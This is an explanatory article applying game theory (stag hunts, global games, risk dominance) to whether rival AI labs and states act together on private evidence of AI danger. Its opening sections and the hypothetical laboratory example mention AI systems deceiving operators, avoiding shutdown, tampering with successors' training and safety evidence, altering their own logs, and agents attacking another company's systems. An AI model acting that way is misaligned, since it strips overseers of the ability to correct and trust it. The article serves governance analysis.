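# Coordination when rivals disagree about whether an AI threat is real

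## Why rivals may need to agree before they act

Companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may receive evidence that an AI system is dangerous. Each may be willing to slow down, contain the system or shut it down, but only if its competitors do so too. Each also has its own evidence, which is uncertain and which the others may not see. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze whether such rivals act together. The branch that fits most closely is the theory of global games, which studies situations where players gain by acting together but each has only private, imperfect evidence of what is at stake.

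### Misaligned AI and joint action

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them directly, and according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers understand very little about which goals a system develops in training. A system can therefore do well in training and pursue something else once conditions change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists this failure among seven warning signs, along with deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The danger is loss of control, in which human operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, this danger is likely to matter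 first in systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work. Those systems could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

Joint action means that enough rivals act for the action to work. It can be narrow. In a hypothetical story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a rogue AI carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Governments find and delete every copy of it, then agree to restrict the size of new training runs, the computations that produce a new model. Joint action can also be as broad as a complete halt to the race, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) stresses would need every relevant company and government.

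Anthropic's chief executive proposed a milder programme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written after AI agents at OpenAI had attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two require agreement between companies or governments.

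These measures differ greatly in ambition and in how much rivals must give up, but for this analysis each rival has two choices. It can act, which means joining the measure and accepting that sacrifice, or continue as before.

### Why acting alone may fail

One reason to agree first is that a rival that stops alone may reduce the danger only briefly or not at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm has moved ahead of safety research. If only the firm that is behind stops, the risk does not change. If only the leader stops, the relief lasts only until the other firm overtakes it.

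Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its own rules. In February 2026 it replaced an earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the change. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful ones went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This conclusion is convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and Anthropic granted that the situation had not yet arisen. However, the new policy promises that if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain catastrophic risk, it will match their safety measures and delay its own development for as long as that takes. This promise depends on evidence about what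 competitors are doing as well as evidence about AI.

Some safeguards are also out of reach for a single company. Anthropic (2026) cites a standard from the research organisation RAND for securing a model against the most capable state attackers. RAND judged the standard currently impossible to meet and expected that meeting it would require help from the national security community.

The remaining obstacle is that whoever slows down alone could lose ground to rivals. Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. They said the industry's proposals depend on mutual action because of competition, planned stock market flotations and a White House unwilling to lose its edge over China. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than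 1,200 people at the leading companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to slow development if it became necessary. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

Acting alone can still be useful. Admitting outside evaluators sets a company back much less than stopping a training run, which is presumably why Anthropic could promise to admit them without waiting for anyone else. The more a rival would lose by taking a measure alone, the more its decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

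### The stag hunt

The table below makes this dependence exact. Suppose two laboratories, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to act, and neither sees the other's decision first. Each cell lists Alder's payoff, then Birch's. A payoff measures how good the outcome is for that laboratory, all things considered.

| | Birch acts | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder acts | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| Alder continues | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

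Payoffs are measured against the outcome in which both laboratories continue, which is set at zero even though the danger remains. If both act, each gains 4. This gain is called the stakes, written θ, and it rises with the true danger because removing a greater danger is worth more. A laboratory that acts alone loses 6 because it gives up its lead and the danger remains. This loss from acting alone is written k. A laboratory that continues while the other acts might gain from the other's restraint. That gain is called the temptation, written t, and is zero in this baseline example.

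A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Birch acts, Alder should act, because it gets 4 by acting and 0 by continuing. If Birch continues, Alder should continue, because it gets −6 by acting and 0 by continuing. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone. The table has two equilibria in which each laboratory makes a definite choice: both act, or both continue. Both laboratories prefer the equilibrium in which they act, but they can get stuck in the one in which they continue.

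Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone comes home with nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, continuing is the best response whatever the other player does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it is a stag hunt, at least where the probability of catastrophe is high enough. The difference matters because assurance about the other side can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

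In a stag hunt, whether Alder should act depends on how likely Birch is to act. With the payoffs above, acting is worth 4 times the probability that Birch acts, minus 6 times the probability that it does not. The result is positive only if Alder thinks the chance that Birch will act is above 60%.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Alder and Birch both know every payoff in the table, but Alder still does not know what Birch will do, because the payoffs allow two equilibria and do not determine which one Birch expects. Settling every fact about the AI would therefore not remove this uncertainty.

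Real laboratories are also uncertain about the danger itself, and so about the stakes. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Direct testing does not always resolve the uncertainty. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low. But it could not conclude from the tests that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available. The company concluded that its doubts made "a weak external case for taking multilateral action".

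Another kind of uncertainty concerns what the rival believes. Alder may be certain that a system is dangerous but not know whether Birch has noticed. Or it may know that Birch is worried but not whether Birch thinks Alder is worried. Game theorists call a belief about another player's beliefs a higher-order belief.

These three kinds of doubt call for different remedies, though people tend to call them all "uncertainty". Better tests reduce doubt about the danger. Showing both laboratories the same evidence reduces doubt about what the other believes, and inspections or binding agreements reduce doubt about what the other will do. Amodei's evaluators would remove much of the doubt about actions, since they would check whether companies keep their commitments. Excellent but secret testing at each laboratory could remove all doubt about the danger and still leave each one unable to predict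 the other.

### How two alarmed laboratories can both continue

Suppose Alder's safety team finds one of its models altering the logs that record its behaviour, and estimates the stakes at 4. This finding is a private signal, meaning evidence that only one rival sees and that may be misleading. In the same week, Birch's team makes a similar discovery and also estimates the stakes at 4. The managers of both laboratories are alarmed, and each laboratory would act at once if it were sure the other would too.

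Alder's managers estimate a 40% chance that Birch will act. Birch may have found no sign of danger, and if it has found one, it cannot know that Alder has too, so it may hold back. Acting gains Alder 4 if Birch also acts and loses it 6 if Birch does not, so the expected value of acting is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2. Continuing is worth 0, so Alder continues. Birch's managers reason the same way and also continue. Each laboratory misses the gain of 4 it would have had if both had acted, although neither dismissed the danger.

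Stronger evidence could have made up for the lack of confidence. Alder would have acted even at 40% confidence if it had put the stakes above 9.

A leak may not change the result. Suppose an engineer moves from Birch to Alder and describes what Birch found. Alder now knows that Birch is alarmed. But Birch has learned nothing about Alder, so it has as much reason to hold back as before, and Alder can work this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes the same regress for a couple trying to find each other in a department store. Each should go to a given floor only if they expect the other to go there, which requires expecting that the other expects them there, and so on.

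Common knowledge would stop the regress. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without its being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who knows. Once one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

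An announcement of this sort can change what people do even when it contains no news. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that at least one face is dirty. The cook announces this and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone who is dirty has wiped her face. At the first ring neither diner moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have seen a clean face, realised that she herself was the dirty one, and wiped off the sauce. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out that her own face was dirty.

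For Alder and Birch, a public warning plays the same role as the cook's announcement. It is evidence that all rivals see, and that each knows the others see. Morris and Shin (2000) use the same idea in *Global Games* to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Traders who care how other traders will respond learn from a public statement what the others have heard, and this can matter more to them than the statement's content.

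A public warning does not guarantee joint action. In the table, both laboratories know the stakes and each knows that the other knows them, yet both continuing is still an equilibrium. The laboratories may also read the same document differently. Many models exclude this by assuming a common prior, meaning that players would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. That is a strong assumption for rivals with different views of AI risk.

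### The question and where the theory comes from

The practical question is how strong the evidence must be before rivals act together, and which of them must know that the other has seen it. The story of Alder and Birch can't be used to settle this, because its 40% was invented. In a global game, such a number can be calculated. Both laboratories' signals come from the same underlying danger, so a laboratory that finds strong evidence can infer that its rival has probably found some too. How much it can infer depends on the precision of the signals, which is one divided by the variance of their errors, so higher precision means more reliable evidence. In the simplest cases, this reasoning leads to a single cutoff, and a rival acts when its estimate of the stakes is above it.

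Economists developed this theory for other purposes. Morris and Shin credit the first study of global games to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in 1993, and they apply the theory to currency crises, bank runs and the pricing of debt. A depositor who would leave her money in the bank if others did the same is in a position much like Alder's.

There are few models of AI rivals, and most are recent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint are both equilibria when the risk of disaster is intermediate, which resembles the two equilibria of the stag hunt. But their firms know how the risk behaves and have no private evidence about it. In Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, only one laboratory has private evidence of danger, and its competitor decides whether to speed up, not whether to join in a shared restraint. Neither model covers two rivals who each have private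 evidence and must decide whether to act together. The results for that case come from work on investors and depositors, and they apply to AI laboratories only to the extent that the laboratories' payoffs have the same structure.

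## Checking that the rivals face a coordination problem

Two laboratories might be playing a game other than a stag hunt, but the results on global games depend on the stag hunt's structure. Before using those results, an analyst has to compare what a rival loses by acting alone with what it gains by continuing when the other acts.

### The payoff table and the test

This table replaces the numbers for Alder and Birch with letters. Each cell again lists Alder's payoff, then Birch's.

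| | Birch acts | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder acts | θ, θ | θ − k, t |
| Alder continues | t, θ − k | 0, 0 |

From here on, k stands for the total amount Alder's payoff falls if Birch doesn't join. In the earlier example the payoff fell from 4 to −6, so k is 10, while Alder's net loss from acting alone is 6. Writing the payoff as θ − k also assumes that acting alone is worth more when the danger is greater, so Alder acts at somewhat lower stakes. If Alder is 40% confident that Birch will join, it acts once the stakes pass 6, whereas with the loss fixed at 6 they had to pass 9.

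If Birch acts, Alder gets θ by acting and t by continuing, so acting is better by θ − t. If Birch continues, acting is better by θ − k. Subtracting the second advantage from the first gives

(θ − t) − (θ − k) = k − t.

The stakes θ cancel out of the comparison, so Birch's acting gives Alder more reason to act if k exceeds t. Economists call such choices strategic complements. Each laboratory continues regardless of what the other does if the stakes are below t, and acts regardless if they are above k. Between t and k each wants to match the other, so both acting and both continuing are equilibria. In that range Alder acts if it thinks the chance that Birch will act is above (k − θ)/(k − t), which is 60% in the earlier example.

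If t exceeds k, Alder is less willing to act when Birch acts, so the choices are strategic substitutes. For stakes between k and t, Alder wants to act only if Birch does not. In equilibrium, one laboratory acts and the other continues, and each would rather be the one that continues.

The standard global-game results do not apply to this second situation. *Coordinating Climate Action Under Uncertainty* (Smyrniotis, 2022) lists what they require: strategic complements, payoffs that vary continuously with the stakes, and extreme values of the stakes at which one choice is best whatever others do. Complements matter because, when Alder has strong evidence, that evidence also suggests that Birch is alarmed and may act. This gives Alder a further reason to act when k exceeds t, but a reason to leave the work to Birch when t exceeds k. Economists have studied global games with substitutes, but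 under different conditions.

A free-riding problem can become a coordination problem as it gets worse. In Smyrniotis's climate example, if forecasters expected 2.5°C of warming, either the United States or China could reach a 2°C goal by switching to clean energy on its own, and each would prefer the other to do it. If the forecast were worse, both would have to switch. Something similar may be true of AI. If any one company could find and delete an escaped system, each might wait for another to pay for it. But slowing research across the industry would require all of them to take part.

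### Three numerical cases

The columns below show how each pair of values for k and t divides up the possible stakes.

| | k = 10, t = 0 | k = 10, t = 6 | k = 3, t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | θ below 0 | θ below 6 | θ below 3 |
| Depends on the other | θ from 0 to 10: both act or both continue | θ from 6 to 10: both act or both continue | θ from 3 to 8: one acts, the other continues |
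| Both act | θ above 10 | θ above 10 | θ above 8 |
| Game at θ = 4 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Free riding |

In the baseline example, where k = 10 and t = 0, a laboratory that is sure the other will hold back gains nothing by carrying on.

Now suppose a laboratory could take its rival's customers during a pause, so that t is 6. At stakes of 4, both laboratories would be better off if both acted, but each does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does. That is a prisoner's dilemma, even though k is still larger than t. If new evidence raised the stakes to 8, the same laboratories would face a coordination problem. So an analyst needs k to exceed t, and needs to believe that the stakes could plausibly exceed t too.

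With k = 3 and t = 8, acting alone is worthwhile and yields 1, but a laboratory that lets the other act gets 8. An example might be paying to find and fix a flaw that every company's models share. Evidence that Alder is alarmed would then give Birch a reason to leave the work to Alder, or even to speed up.

### The objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people argue that AI companies and states would keep racing even if they all understood the danger. The blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one version of this argument: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The usual reasoning is that if we do not build the technology, someone else will, probably China.

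That reasoning shows that k is large, because a rival that stops alone hands over the lead. But k is also large in a stag hunt. For the race to be a prisoner's dilemma, each side must also want to keep racing when certain the other has stopped, which requires t to exceed θ. This needs a separate argument, which becomes harder to make as the danger grows, because a lone racer can also lose control of its system.

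Some models get a prisoner's dilemma by leaving the danger out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple, ψ, of its opponent's. The paper leaves out misalignment because it is a future risk, while defeat by an opponent is an immediate one. Suppose slowing down reduces a country's capability by x units. Then k and t both equal ψx, while the gain from slowing together is (ψ − 1)x, which is always smaller. Each country does better by continuing, and by the same amount whatever its opponent does.

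In other settings, the rivals have nothing to gain from joint restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a two-player game in which each player earns 1 per round if both develop safely and 2 if both develop unsafely, so the stakes in each round are 1 minus 2, or −1. If only one develops safely, that player earns 0.6 and the other earns 2.4. Joint safety pays more over the whole game only if the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, and even then the unsafe choice remains tempting in every round.

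Adding the danger to a race model can change the conclusion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start from a prisoner's dilemma, but joint restraint becomes stable in their model once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues informally that racers overestimate the benefit of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, t is smaller than the racers think.

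### Models in which restraint depends on trust

The most explicit attempt to find out which game states are playing comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost every task, or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control. Four variables describe the situation:

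- the capability gap, Δ, between the leading state and the other;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is low when a small lead in capability almost settles who wins.

Two thresholds determine what a state does. Write s for the probability that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), B for (1 − s)/σ, and q for the chance that the state would lose if both made the same choice. A state pauses when its rival pauses if

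C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and pauses even when its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause (Safe Harmony). Between the thresholds, each state pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust). The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is more capable. With a capability gap of 0.2 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races to overtake it.

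These results can be expressed in terms of the payoff table. For the equal states, k exceeds t at every value of C. When C is 5, θ is about 0.83, t is 0.41 and k is 0.93. Each state then needs about 20% confidence in the other, compared with about 79% when C is 2. k and t also rise with the danger, which they don't do in the simple table, but they rise more slowly than θ.

The range of C that produces the Trust world also depends on the other variables. Raising σ to 0.2 shifts the range to about 0.8 to 2.2, because a state that is less sure of winning by racing gives up less by pausing. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 gives a range of about 0.8 to 5.9.

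A few of the model's assumptions favour restraint. A state that pauses removes all the risk from its own system and can still win, so a joint pause ends with one state safely holding superintelligence. Both states also know C and agree on it. Roussel and colleagues think competition dominates at present, but they argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. These are weak evidence of how governments would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

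Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put survival first. A system that could defeat any army would also be an existential threat to its owner if it escaped control. Rivals who saw it coming might attack before it was finished. Whoever controlled it at home could overpower a democracy's checks and balances. They conclude that winning is worth much less than the racers suppose, and that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

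Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. Their argument requires a lone racer to get 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Measured from the payoff when both race, θ is 9, t is 1 and k is 10, which is close to the baseline case. They stress that even a mild preference for joint restraint would be enough.

Their own example shows how fragile that restraint could be. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if inspections reduced the chance of China building to below 10%. The argument has less force for anyone who expects AI to bring gradual military gains, since both the prize and the danger would be smaller.

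### Why greater danger may not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds almost the opposite. In the model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. If the deployed system is misaligned, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. When a player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, D appears on both sides and cancels, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

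Suppose the technology is worth 6 to the winner and nothing to the loser. It costs 1 to deploy, it is safe with probability 0.5, and D is 10. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 10 = −5. A player therefore deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. Here it runs from 2 to 12, and if D doubles to 20, it runs from 2 to 22.

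This result depends on the assumption that the race is under way and that a player who waits will see the rival deploy. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither deploys. Suppose that outcome were available and worth 0, and that when both rush, each is equally likely to be first. Rushing would then give each player −4 on average. Measured from that payoff, θ is 4, t is 1 and k is 5, which makes the suicide region a stag hunt. Doubling D raises θ to 9 and k to 10 but leaves t at 1, so the confidence each player needs in the other falls from 25% to about 11%. However, k always exceeds θ, so no amount of danger would make a player hold back alone.

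On this reading, Tan's model and the trust models are compatible but differ over whether joint restraint is still an option. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in a stag hunt an agreement can work by changing what each player expects the other to do. He allows that a player would return to an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits if it could verify that its rival was far from able to deploy. Once the rival came close, a player about to lose might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

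Fear of catastrophe can also make each side less willing to let the other deploy first, if each thinks it is the more careful one. A player that believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4 gains an extra 0.1 × D by deploying first, which grows with D.

### Sharing the hazard, and watching the other side

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster adds to a hazard that would destroy all of them. With N laboratories, each counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier, including better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, with three laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3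 percentage points. Under a common rule for all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay.

The racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% probability of catastrophe, which a common rule lowers to 6%. The 75% is an input to the scenario. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the probability to about 4%. In both cases, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would fail, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up from that pace.

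The laboratories still respond to each other. Near an even race among N laboratories, the others slow down when one does if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value a laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. This condition is close to the test of k against t. Two laboratories always meet it, while four meet it only if the prize is more than eight times that value. Gan's three laboratories are exactly at the threshold. If one of them slows to the common pace, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. So the laboratories' choices can be complements even when full restraint is not an equilibrium.

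Gan's laboratories each choose one constant pace, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms observe each other and respond, and restraint can then last. In their model, α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard. Starting with the firms level and no further ahead than safety research allows, lasting restraint is an equilibrium when that hazard is at least

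(1 − g)(α − β),

which is the growth in profit that the firms give up by moving together at the pace of safety research. Racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and at a hazard of 0.9 either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down at that hazard against a rival that never will gets about 1.5% less than by racing.

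Between the two cutoffs, the threat that both firms will race forever after any breach is enough to sustain restraint. The threat works less well if firms can hide new models until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, restraint then survives only if the rival notices soon enough. Higher hazard, faster safety progress and greater patience all favour restraint.

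The type of game therefore depends partly on the measure that rivals are considering. In a joint slowdown with quick detection of cheating, a rival gains little by continuing in secret, so t is small, whereas t remains large under an unmonitored pledge. Sharing the prize also reduces the temptation, and in Tan's model an equal split removes the incentive to deploy first.

Rivals may also disagree about which game they are in. In the example with two equal states, a state that puts the harm from losing control at 1 would race whatever the other did, while one that puts it at 5 would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to future work. A global game can model this uncertainty by letting the possible stakes range from below t to above k.

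## Finding how strong the evidence must be

If Alder and Birch both know the stakes exactly, the baseline payoffs (k = 10, t = 0) do not determine what they will do at any stakes between 0 and 10. The outcome becomes predictable if each laboratory instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the stakes, even when the errors are tiny. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved this for games with two players and two choices in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*.

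### Two estimates of the same danger

Suppose each laboratory's private signal equals the true stakes plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Before seeing its signal, neither laboratory had reason to think one level of stakes more likely than another, so if Alder's signal is 4, its best estimate of the stakes is also 4. Birch's signal is probably close to 4 too, but it has its own error, so Alder is less sure of Birch's signal than of the stakes.

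Each laboratory follows a strategy, which is a rule that gives its choice for every signal it might receive. When Alder's signal is x, its expected gain from acting is

x − 10 × (the probability that Birch continues).

The difficulty is that this probability depends on Birch's strategy, which depends on what Birch expects of Alder.

### How certainty spreads from the extremes

The solution is to start with signals so extreme that expectations about the other player do not matter. Alder acts if its signal is above 10, because acting is worthwhile even if Birch is certain to continue. Alder continues if its signal is below 0, because acting would be a mistake even if Birch were certain to act. Game theorists call these choices dominant because they are best whatever the other player does. Birch has the same dominant choices at the same signals.

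Now suppose Alder's signal is 9. Alder would continue if it were certain that Birch would too. But Birch acts whenever its signal is above 10, and Alder puts the chance of that at 24%. Even if Birch continued at every lower signal, acting would be worth 9 − 10 × 0.76 = 1.4 to Alder, so Alder acts. By the same calculation, Alder acts at every signal above 8.52.

Birch also acts above 8.52, for the same reason. Once Alder realises this, acting becomes worthwhile for it at somewhat lower signals, and each further round of this reasoning lowers the threshold again. Similar reasoning raises the signal below which a laboratory continues, starting from 0. A laboratory with a signal of 1 would act only if it were at least 90% confident that the other would act too, and it can't be that confident when the other continues at every signal below 0. The table shows both thresholds after each round.

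| Round | Continues at any signal below | Acts at any signal above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 8.52 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 6.86 |
| 6 | 3.99 | 6.01 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 5.30 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 |

Economists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Only one cutoff is a best response to itself, so the two limits always meet. Levin (2006) sets out the proof in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*.

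### The even-odds rule

That cutoff is 5 because acting is worth 0 to a laboratory with that signal. Suppose Birch acts above 5 and Alder's signal is 5. Birch's signal is as likely to be above Alder's as below it, so Alder puts the chance that Birch will act at one half, and acting is worth 5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0. With a higher signal, the stakes are larger and Birch is more likely to act, so Alder acts. A cutoff of 7 would not last. A laboratory with a signal of 7 would also put the chance at one half, but acting would be worth 7 − 10 × 0.5 = 2, so it would want to act at lower signals too.

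Morris and Shin call the even-odds belief Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who suggested treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Here the belief is derived rather than assumed, because Alder's signal carries no information about whether it is the higher or lower of the two signals.

Levin gives the general rule for two players with the same payoffs. Average the gain from acting over the other player's two choices, and find the stakes at which the average is zero. In the payoff table, that gives

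½(θ − t) + ½(θ − k) = 0, so the cutoff is (k + t)/2.

Without temptation, the cutoff is k/2. When k is 10, a temptation of 6 raises the cutoff from 5 to 8. Reducing either k or t by 1 lowers the cutoff by 0.5, so an inspection scheme that removes some of the temptation lowers it as much as an equal reduction in the loss from acting alone. The formula holds only if k exceeds t.

When the stakes are between 0 and 5, the baseline laboratories forgo a joint action that would have helped both. This explains the story in which each laboratory estimated the stakes at 4. That story used an invented figure of 40% for Alder's confidence in Birch, but we can now calculate the figure. With a signal of 4, Alder thinks there is a 24% chance that Birch's signal is above 5. This is below the 60% Alder needs, so it continues.

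The size of the errors affects how reliably the laboratories make the same choice, but not this cutoff. If the true stakes are 6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has an 84% chance of acting. There is a 71% chance that both act and a 27% chance that exactly one does and suffers the loss from acting alone. If the standard deviation is 0.1, both almost certainly act.

Morris and Shin also show that the laboratories need not start out treating all levels of danger as equally likely. If the errors are small enough, the cutoff is nearly the same whatever belief the laboratories share at the start, although precise public information can bring back several equilibria.

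The same rule can be applied to models of AI in which the players know the danger exactly. In the two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the danger is the maximum risk of disaster. Suppose each player must choose between always developing safely and always developing unsafely. A safe player gets 59 if the other is also safe and 5.4 if the other is unsafe. An unsafe player gets 121.6 if the other is safe and 68 if the other is also unsafe, in each case multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Both players choose unsafe development when the risk is below 51.5% and safe development when it is above 92.1%. In between, both outcomes are equilibria. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the two choices are equally good when the risk is about 66%. Players with slightly inaccurate private estimates of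 the risk would therefore develop safely only above about 66%, although at any risk above about 13% both would be better off if both developed safely than if neither did.

In general, two identical rivals act if each needs less than 50% confidence that the other will act too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states each needed about 79% confidence when losing control was twice as bad as a safe win was good, and about 20% when it was five times as bad. If each state had a private estimate of how bad losing control would be, both would race in the first case and pause in the second.

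### Risk dominance and unequal exposure

Carlsson and van Damme stated their result in terms of risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had proposed for choosing between two equilibria. Each player would lose something by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one for which the product of the two players' losses is larger. At stakes of 4, a laboratory loses 4 by abandoning joint action and 6 by acting while the other continues. The products are 16 for joint action and 36 for both continuing, so both continuing is risk dominant, even though both laboratories prefer joint action.

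Harsanyi and Selten originally thought that rational players would choose the equilibrium that was better for both, and used risk dominance only when this criterion did not decide between the equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium instead. As the errors in the players' signals shrink to zero, the elimination argument rules out every other equilibrium.

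Their theorem also covers rivals with unequal costs. Suppose acting alone costs Alder k₁ = 10 and Birch k₂ = 30, with no temptation, and the stakes are the same for both. Each needs confidence of 1 − θ/k in the other. When a laboratory's signal is exactly at its own cutoff, it has some level of confidence that the other will act. Alder's confidence at its cutoff and Birch's at its cutoff always add up to 100%, because the chance that Birch's signal is higher than Alder's by a certain amount mirrors the chance that Alder's is lower than Birch's by that amount. Hence

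(1 − θ/k₁) + (1 − θ/k₂) = 1, so the cutoff is k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂).

If the costs are 10 for Alder and 30 for Birch, the cutoff is 300/40 = 7.5. At that level, Alder needs 25% confidence in Birch, and Birch needs 75% confidence in Alder. Both requirements can be met together because Alder's cutoff is slightly lower than Birch's (about 7.48 and 7.57 when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1). The same method applies when there is temptation, but each laboratory then needs confidence of (k − θ)/(k − t).

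If both laboratories faced the average cost of 20, the cutoff would be 10, so unequal costs make joint action easier here. The cutoff also depends much more on the less exposed laboratory's cost. Reducing Alder's cost from 10 to 9 lowers the cutoff by about 0.58, whereas reducing Birch's from 30 to 29 lowers it by about 0.06. In this model, someone with limited means of protecting laboratories that act alone would do more good by helping Alder, even though Birch has more to lose, because Alder's greater willingness to act also reassures Birch.

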